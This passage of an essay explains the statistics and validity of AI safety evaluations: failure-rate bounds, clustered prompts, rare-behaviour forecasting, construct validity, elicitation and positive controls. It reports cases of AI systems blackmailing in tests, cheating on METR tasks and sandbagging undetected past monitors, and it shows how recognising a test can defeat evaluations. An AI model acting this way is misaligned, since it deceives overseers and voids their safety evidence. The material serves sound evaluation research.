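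Kaur makes the same point about human attackers. An expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different operator or random seed, using nothing from the first. She thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her formulas by counting each message as a separate trial.

Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gives the number of prompts that led to a bad response, but not the number of bad responses. According to Kaur, the company tested 328 prompts, and for four of them the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that lead to such a response is therefore 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures. That rate is closer to what a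 deployment claim needs, because users receive responses.

Even with the right unit, trials can overlap. Test writers often produce prompts in families, by rewording a template or changing a detail, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides *n* by the "design effect", which is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The result is the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

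If the invented developer's 520 prompts came in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample about 274. The bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the effective sample would be about 153 and the bound about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this calculation is only an approximation and recommends publishing the exact bound for the raw count alongside a bound from a statistical model that accounts for the clustering directly.

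The correlation describes how failures cluster, so it can't be estimated from a test without failures. The developer has to assume an upper limit for it or use a figure from a test that did produce failures.

The same correction shows why repeating tests helps less than writing new ones. If the developer ran each of its 40 agent tasks 10 times, it would have 400 runs. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, those runs would count as about 73 independent tasks and give a bound of about 4%. Running 400 different tasks once each would give a bound of about 0.7%.

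### The same limits in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone was testing language models. The target most often quoted for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if a system met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and the system would be one of many on board.

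In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a target like this. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure would be more than a million years when testing a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

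Developers normally fix the failures they find, but testing can still take too long even when a safety case counts the resulting improvement. Butler and Finelli showed this with data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. Between the first repair and the sixth, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

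Littlewood and Strigini explain why fixing bugs brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining ones rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the developer can't assume that the system is at least as safe as before, and may need another long run without failures to show it. An AI developer that retrains its model after every harmful answer faces the same difficulty.

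They also calculated that, if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without failing. It therefore has an even chance of running for another *t*₀ hours without failing. Applied to tasks instead of hours, the formula gives the invented agent, which has completed 40 tasks without a harmful action, about a 2% chance of completing the next 2,000 without one, but the developer's claim requires a 99% chance.

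Few people would start with no opinion, and evidence from earlier systems can justify a better starting point. But Littlewood and Strigini show that to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably last a million hours, an observer essentially has to believe it already.

Self-driving cars illustrate how the amount of testing needed depends on how rare the failure is. American driving results in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive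 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

The calculations so far treat every trial as a pass or a fail, so they leave out information about how close a model came to giving a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use this information to predict failures that no test has yet produced.

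Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, define a prompt's "elicitation probability" as the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour of concern. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always look safe if someone tries it once, but it is more worrying than one at 1 in a billion, and researchers can measure the difference.

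Their method works like this:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the test set.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to much smaller fractions. For a deployment with 100,000 prompts, read off the score that only one prompt in 100,000 should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

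The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the tail has the shape of the Gumbel distribution, which makes this plot approximately straight at the high end.

Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Someone who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have seen the dangerous behavior.

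To test this, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Kaur's ceiling for a whole evaluation is 100,000 prompts, which looks low for short prompts that a computer can write and score. They measured how likely four models were to produce a particular harmful sentence in response to each request. Then they fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 of the requests and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

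Across these settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although the probabilities themselves were mostly tiny. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all of the scores.

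The probability of one exact sentence takes little computation to find, but it is a somewhat artificial measure because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or more full answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

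They also tried forecasting behaviour that no user had asked for. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different background instructions and multiple-choice questions about, for example, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

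The method also predicts the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, which can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous.

All of this relies on test and deployment prompts coming from the same distribution. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, but the simulated ones did not. The forecasts also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they could not check this. Because the line depends on only ten points, an unusual test set can tilt it badly.

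The invented developer could reasonably apply the method to its 520 prompts to forecast behavior on 50,000 similar ones. The method is poorly suited to its 40 agent tasks. The ten tasks with the highest elicitation probabilities would make up a quarter of the set, which is too large a share to count as an extreme tail. Measuring each task's probability with 100 runs of up to two hours each would take up to 8,000 hours. If none of those runs produced a harmful action, every measured probability would be zero and there would be no line to fit.

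## Checking that the tests measure what the claim is about

The calculations so far assume that testers can count harmful results. But safety cases usually make claims about abstract properties that nobody can measure directly, such as whether a model can deceive its overseers or tends to exceed its instructions. Researchers call such a property a construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives an example from mathematics. Evaluators can directly measure a model's accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, but "mathematical reasoning" is a construct, which they can measure only through proxies.

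A test has construct validity if its scores reflect what people use them to judge. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) uses personality testing as a comparison. If people who score high on an extraversion questionnaire don't behave like extraverts in real life, the questionnaire is measuring something else. Similarly, a score on proxy tasks is evidence about a dangerous capability or tendency only if the tasks represent it. A bigger gap between the measurement and the claim requires a stronger justification.

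*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common ways a measure can fail to capture the property it is meant to measure. It can cover only part of the property, as when a test of stealth includes hiding files but not misleading people. Something other than the property can also affect the score, as when graders prefer fluent answers.

### Five checks on a test

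Someone writing or reviewing a safety case can check a test's validity like this:

1. Name the property, and write down what counts as a pass and as a failure.
2. Work out what a system with the property would do in the tests, and what a system without it would do.
3. Look for other explanations of the score.
4. Change the wording, format and scoring, and see whether the result holds up.
5. Compare the result with a slower, more realistic measure.

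In guidance for a grant programme, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers to state precisely what they are measuring. But experts may not agree on what counts as the property being measured. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks. One of them, who works on mental health, held training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation to get his experts to agree on which answers were harmful. When experts disagree about how to label answers, a model's score depends partly on who did the labelling.

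The second check can disqualify much of the evidence. The invented developer's claim is about unauthorised actions, so the tests need to measure the agent's tendency to get around restrictions. When a restriction blocks its work, an agent with this tendency would sometimes bypass it rather than stop and ask. Only tasks that contain a restriction can reveal this. Suppose only 6 of the 40 tasks do. The other 34 would have shown no unauthorised actions whether or not the agent had the tendency, so they provide no evidence about it. With six relevant trials instead of 40, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 7.2% to 39%.

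A clean result can also have an innocent-looking cause that has little to do with safety. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests agents with tools against people who try to talk them into forbidden actions. A run ends safely if the agent takes no forbidden action and leaves the database in the right state. An AI judge examined 100 runs that ended safely and found an explicit refusal in only 58 of them. The benchmark's rules don't count confusion, failed execution, silent non-compliance or simply handing the user to a human as refusals. Two human annotators agreed with the judge 95% of the time on average. The sample was stratified across models and settings, so 42% is not an estimate of how often agents end safely without refusing. But an agent that avoided harm only because it was confused might cause harm once a developer makes it more competent. (Sandbagging is another possible explanation, and needs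 checks of its own.)

Changing a test's wording and format shows how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the test. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional user in a test. Before Anthropic published its method, researchers at Scale AI built their own version and got notably different results, which they describe in *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*. In Anthropic's test, the model controlled a simulated desktop, while Scale AI's test used only text. Anthropic's prompt also stated that every alternative to blackmail was impossible or had already failed. Neither version is the correct one, so a general claim about the model's tendency to blackmail people has to explain both results. A narrower claim about what the model does when told it has no other option needs only Anthropic's result.

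Scoring rules can matter as much as prompts. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The right rule depends on the intended use. If engineers can rerun a failed task or choose the best of several outputs, a score based on a single attempt understates the performance they will get.

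For the last check, evaluators need a test closer to real use. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the AI Security Institute simulates a model's work inside an AI company to see whether the model would undermine safety research. Such simulations are expensive, but a developer can run some models or tasks through both a simulation and a cheaper test to see whether the cheaper test predicts the simulation's result. The industry participants whom Li and colleagues interviewed did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations, relying instead on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. Five interviews can't establish what the whole industry does, but these participants build benchmarks themselves.

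### DeepMind's tests of stealth and awareness

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro used five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini did poorly on the two strongest stealth tests, which required it to cover its tracks and to get prohibited content past a monitor. It also failed many of the situational awareness tasks. Barrett and colleagues examined what claims those results could support.

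The reviewers found that only those two stealth tests provided meaningful evidence for DeepMind's claim. A third required the model to break rules strategically over a long task, but a model could fail it through poor planning or exploration rather than a lack of stealth. They thought the remaining two provided weak evidence *against* the claim. One of these tested whether a model could sway a person's decision without detection, and current models managed this 35–56% of the time. That test measured persuasion more than stealth, so even this result provides little evidence about stealth.

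Nine of the eleven awareness tests were versions of the configuration-file task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. DeepMind describes situational awareness as knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts, and seeking new information, but the tests mainly covered using such facts to remove an obstacle. DeepMind had few human results to compare with its stealth scores, and the reviewers objected that it had chosen the pass mark for awareness arbitrarily.

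Barrett and colleagues then used the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio to grade the evidence for three claims about each ability. The possible grades were strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, neutral, and disconfirming.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent the ability (proxy validity) | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks (benchmark performance) | Moderate | Moderate |
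| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment (transfer) | Weak | Weak |

Gemini's failures in DeepMind's tasks support the second claim, that it can't reliably cover its tracks in those tasks, better than the third, that it lacks enough stealth to cause trouble in deployment. The failures would be surprising if the second claim were false. They would be less surprising if the third were false, because the stealth Gemini needs in deployment might depend on tools or memory that the tests left out, or take a form they didn't cover.

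Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of failing the tasks if it lacks the ability in question, and a 30% chance if it reliably has the narrow ability. Failure is then three times as likely when the ability is missing, so a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the model lacked it should raise that to 75% after seeing the model fail. But if the model had the broader ability that matters in deployment, it might still have a 70% chance of failing these tasks. In that case, the reader should move only from 50% to about 56%.

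The reviewers didn't publish numbers like these, because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. Their grades are also judgements, and they found the grading process more useful for structuring their thinking than for the grades it produced. Still, DeepMind can use the grades to see where better evidence would help. For example, testing the whole agent with its tools and memory would address the third claim.

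Developers still make this kind of claim. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

### Asking a model what it would do

DeepMind at least had the model carry out tasks, whereas in many safety tests evaluators only describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argued in March 2026 that these answers are a poor guide to how agents behave.

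They criticise using these questionnaires to judge a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it is able to do. In one example, from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model plays a babysitter who has to choose between exposing a child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. In another, from MACHIAVELLI, it picks numbered options in a text adventure. To conclude from such answers that an agent is safe, an evaluator has to assume that the answers match what the model does inside agent software, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to the others that matter.

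Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption and list four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and an agent at work:

- *Inputs:* a questionnaire gives a short description with the important facts picked out, while an agent has to find them among everything else it receives.
- *Outputs:* the questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers, while an agent can run commands and use tools in many combinations.
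- *Interactions:* the agent acts on an environment and receives new information from it, instead of giving one answer.
- *Internal processing:* the agent software structures the model's reasoning and planning.

They illustrate the first difference with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads in its prompt that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it has the opportunity to copy itself secretly, and it has to answer whether it will. The agent version contains lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office chatter, a cheerful email about an upgrade and a folder of deployment files. The agent would have to work out for itself that it is about to be replaced and that it could copy itself, and no one asks it to choose.

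A questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour and report it honestly. People are often bad at this too, so psychologists check questionnaire answers against what people do.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that the assumption about agent software is still an open empirical question. The four differences they describe show that answers and actions could diverge, but don't establish how often this happens. If several models' answers predicted their behaviour in realistic agent tests, the questionnaire would be a useful proxy that is easy to run. Until someone has shown this for the relevant behaviour, a developer can't treat good answers as evidence that an agent is safe. The invented developer's 520 prompts have the same weakness, because the model answered them only in text.

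### Single prompts, refusals and long conversations

Even when a claim is only about a model's answers, testing one prompt and one reply may not show how the model behaves in a longer conversation. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on the weaknesses of safety evaluations, including tests that use single prompts. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the paper's warning that people extract harmful information "through gradual escalation", so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Anthropic also warns that results can change with the order of the answer options, or when evaluators switch from multiple-choice to open questions.

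Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of the paper's examples. A user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and the conversation gradually turns into planning a romance scam. Each question may look harmless by itself, so Anthropic grades the whole conversation and fails the model if any of its answers is inappropriate.

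Single-prompt and multi-turn tests can rank models differently. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, which sells AI security products, reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with a single prompt and 24.68% of the time over several turns. For the Claude models, the ranges were 2.19–3.64% and 11.16–16.20%. GPT-5.4 is therefore within the Claude range on single-prompt tests but does clearly worse than all the Claude models over several turns.

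Part of the increase may come from giving the attacker more chances. If each attempt has a 2.74% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 24% of the time. The ninefold increase for GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't by itself show that gradual escalation works. But for the Claude models, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 20–31% of the time, about twice the rates that Cisco measured. Repetition alone can't easily explain the change in ranking, which suggests that the longer attacks also measure something that single prompts miss.

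A realistic user responds to what the model says, so evaluators can't write every turn of a conversation in advance and often have a second AI model play the user. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user has a persona, a hidden adversarial goal and a planned objective for each turn. Its instructions stay the same for every model under test, but its messages adapt to the replies. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5 for this role after five internal experts rated the candidates' realism without knowing which was which. They also checked whether repeated conversations covered the same objectives. These checks are sensible, but five colleagues' impressions of realism are weaker evidence than a comparison with real users' conversations.

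Anthropic's other main complaint is about refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, while leaving people in crisis without support. On *RefusalBench*, a test with prompts about biological research, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless ones ranged from 3% to 91%. A model that refuses 91% of harmless prompts may be reacting to the topic rather than recognising danger. If so, its refusals of dangerous prompts are weak evidence that it would refuse a dangerous request in unfamiliar words.

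*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the benchmarks it reviewed score safety as pass or fail, without regard to severity. It also points out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. A safety case with a threshold in deaths or dollars needs an argument for how a change in the score affects the number of deaths or the dollar losses.

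Using an AI judge to grade answers can add another source of error. Anthropic warns that these judges may miss harmful information, or score longer answers and models from their own developer too highly. For example, a judge might pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic recommends checking AI judges against human experts. Without this check, a low rate of harmful answers may reflect harmful answers that the judge missed.

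### When tests overstate the danger

Poor proxies can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. This can happen in biology, where much of the testing consists of questions with fixed answers. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests make models easy to compare, and readers can see what a score means by looking at sample questions. But the tests measure knowledge, and making a pathogen also takes practical skill.

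Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model could answer every question correctly and still add little if its users could have found the same answers online or if they fail at the lab work anyway.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. Yet companies' results on biological tests from that period often looked strong, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Inferring from strong scores that novices could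 now do the laboratory work would have overstated the danger.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. With groups of about equal size, those percentages correspond to roughly four successes against five. A standard 95% interval around the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI nearly tripling the completion rate or cutting it by more than three quarters. If AI had doubled the rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would lower that chance to less than one in ten. The more realistic measure is therefore closer to the claim but much less precise.

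It is also out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that this was no longer true of its newer models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*).

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 that November show that the choice of measure can change the conclusion even within one exercise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert teams had 16 hours to work on demanding scientific problems. In a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for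 an earlier model. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results support a claim that the model saves experts time, but not a claim that they can produce a workable plan with it. The time savings are also estimates by participants and graders, not measurements against teams that worked without the model.

Tests of an agent's tendencies can overstate danger too. After a security incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic simulated the situation and tested two newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company found concerning. Before each harmful action, the model had stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. The test overstates the danger if the models would hold back on a real system, but not if they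 would sometimes mistake a real system for a simulation.

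## Checking that the model showed what it can and would do

Even a well-designed test records only what a model did during the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets only a lower bound on the model's ability, while an inability argument needs an upper bound. A failure provides an upper bound only if the model was trying as hard as it ever will, with tools and prompts as good as any it will ever get.

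### Why a model can do less in a test than in use

Three different problems can make a model look weaker or safer in a test than it is, and they damage different claims:

- *Weak elicitation:* the testers did not bring out what the model can do, perhaps because they gave it poor tools or a clumsy prompt. This damages claims that the model lacks an ability.
- *Sandbagging:* the model deliberately did worse than it could. This also damages claims of inability, and ordinary effort by the testers may not fix it.
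- *Behaviour that changes with evaluation awareness:* the model recognised the test and acted more carefully than it would have otherwise. This damages claims about what the model tends to do.

Recognising a test undermines the evidence only if it changes how the model behaves. Testers therefore have to find out how often a model recognises their tests and whether it behaves differently when it does.

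The hypothetical developer claims that its agent is very unlikely to take damaging unauthorised actions. Because this claim is about what the agent will do, the main threat to it is evaluation awareness. Weak elicitation and sandbagging would matter more if the developer added a fallback argument about what the agent can do, such as that it could not break out of its sandbox even if it tried.

How thoroughly testers must elicit a model's abilities depends on where the harm would come from. Barnett and Thiergart note that if the concern is human misuse, testers only have to elicit what an attacker could. If the concern is a misaligned model acting by itself, testers have to elicit whatever the model can do for its own purposes, which may include abilities that no tester has found.

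### Stronger prompts, tools and fine-tuning

Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024 in which weak scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around a model, made the model look far less capable than it was. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then improved the scaffolding, and the same model scored 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

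Goemans and colleagues describe what a thorough effort would involve. The testers try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build agent software around it, and fine-tune it on examples of the task. They develop these improvements on a separate set of practice tasks, and stop when the model no longer fails for silly reasons and further work brings little improvement. They also compare their methods with those on public leaderboards for AI agents to check that they are keeping up. An independent reviewer then reads their report and the records of individual runs.

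A modest effort to draw out the model's abilities may be enough for a claim about amateur attackers, but a claim about skilled, well-funded attackers needs the best methods available. Even those methods leave gaps, because some groups keep their best methods private, and a government might have a secret collection of vulnerabilities that would make far better training examples than the testers have.

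Fine-tuning is also the usual answer to sandbagging, because training a model directly on successful examples should make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability. Goemans and colleagues warn that this can fail if the examples suit the model badly, or if the model doesn't apply what it learned to new tasks. Barnett and Thiergart add that it works only for abilities that people can demonstrate, which excludes types of attack that no human has discovered.

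A developer can no longer dismiss sandbagging on the ground that its model couldn't do it. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that frontier models had this ability, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when instructed to, could underperform in evaluations without being detected by monitors built specifically to catch sandbagging. Because the testers asked for this behaviour, the result is not evidence that the model tends to sandbag.

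Pushing a model to score well can cause the opposite problem, where it scores well without doing the task. This happened in June when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was trying to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

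The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these methods measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved properly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

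The choice of scoring method could decide whether an inability argument succeeds. Suppose a safety case required a time horizon below 50 hours. The model would pass under the standard method, with its whole interval below the limit, but fail under the other two. Developers should therefore choose the scoring rule before the test and still report the results from the other methods. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so testers should record that wording too.

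### Positive controls

After a serious attempt to elicit harm has failed, a reader still needs to know whether the attempt would have worked on a dangerous model. Kaur provides a way to calculate this. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the procedure elicits harm if the model is unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so if the model is safe. (A safe model here is one with an acceptable level of risk, which may still produce something that the scorers count as harmful.) A failed attempt then provides this much evidence of safety, measured in bits:

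|log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]|

Each bit of evidence halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9), which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A 50% chance that the model is unsafe would become 10%. If prompts from a fixed list elicit harm from an unsafe model once in 1,000 tries and from a safe one once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence.

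Now suppose a second team would also succeed against 85% of safe models. The fraction becomes 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and the evidence falls to 0.58 bits. The reader's probability that the model is unsafe should fall only from 50% to 40%. Five independent campaigns by the second team provide 2.92 bits, less than one campaign by the first. Both teams have the same 90% success rate against unsafe models, which is why Kaur thinks attack success rates are a poor way to judge a red team. If *q*₀ were also 90%, a failure would provide no evidence.

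To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. They run the whole procedure on it and count how often they elicit the capability. If they can't elicit it from a model that has it, failing to elicit it from the new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the resulting success rates. *q*₀ is harder to estimate, because testers would need a model already known to be acceptably safe. If they can put an upper limit on *q*₀, they can calculate the minimum evidence that a failed attempt provides.

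The invented developer could train a copy of version 1.0 to work around restrictions and run it on the six agent tasks that contain a restriction. If the copy broke the restriction in five tasks and the testers' scoring caught it in only two, the original's clean record would partly reflect poor scoring. A good result on this control would show only that the tests catch models that break restrictions often, as the copy does. An agent that broke a restriction once in 1,000 tasks would still nearly always pass, for the statistical reasons already given.

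A positive control can also mislead if the real model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the attackers succeed 90% of the time against the reference model, but an unsafe version of the new model would recognise half of their attempts as tests and behave well in them. The true *q*₁ is then 45%. With *q*₀ at 10%, a failed attempt provides 0.71 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

More testing would eventually make up for that loss if the model recognised some attempts and missed others at random, but not if it recognises the whole test suite. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model would spot the test environment and behave well throughout. A clean record is then at least a tenth as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, however many tasks the testers add. A reader who starts with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe can never get below about 9%.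 Kaur argues more generally that if a model's behaviour throughout testing follows from a single decision, all the tests together can reveal no more than that decision does.

The same reasoning applies to tools that look for sandbagging. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that monitoring of its internal use of Claude Opus 5 had found no instances of sandbagging. How reassuring this is depends on how often the monitoring would catch a model that did sandbag. OpenAI's test of Astra was in effect a positive control for OpenAI's own monitors, and they failed it. Anthropic uses a different monitoring system, so that failure doesn't show that its monitoring would also fail, but the system would need a similar check before finding no sandbagging could provide much evidence that there was none.

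### Tests drawn from real use

Testers can also make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI restored the conversation and files up to the last turn and had both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol complete that turn. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses, so neither model could affect a real system. OpenAI's monitor then graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, with 3 meaning something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

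Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 for Sol (0.135%). Both models faced the same tasks, so the difference can't be due to one getting easier work. The tasks also came from real use, so OpenAI didn't have to guess what its engineers would ask for.

The simulation was not perfectly realistic. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one from the original work and one from Astra's simulated turn, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would have meant it couldn't tell them apart. This is a good result, but Sol is the older model, and Astra might notice clues that Sol misses. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models.

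Each model completed only the final turn of a conversation that had already happened, so the test could not reveal habits that build up over days of independent work. The invented developer has no earlier agent that worked for days, so it would have no records of such work to replay. It could start with records of shorter sessions, but would still need other evidence about long ones.

### Comparing behaviour when the model does and does not recognise the test

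Since no test is perfectly realistic, testers also need to check whether a model's recognition that it is being tested changes the results. The simplest way is to set aside the runs in which the model mentions being tested and see whether the conclusion still holds. When OpenAI removed every replayed task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record.

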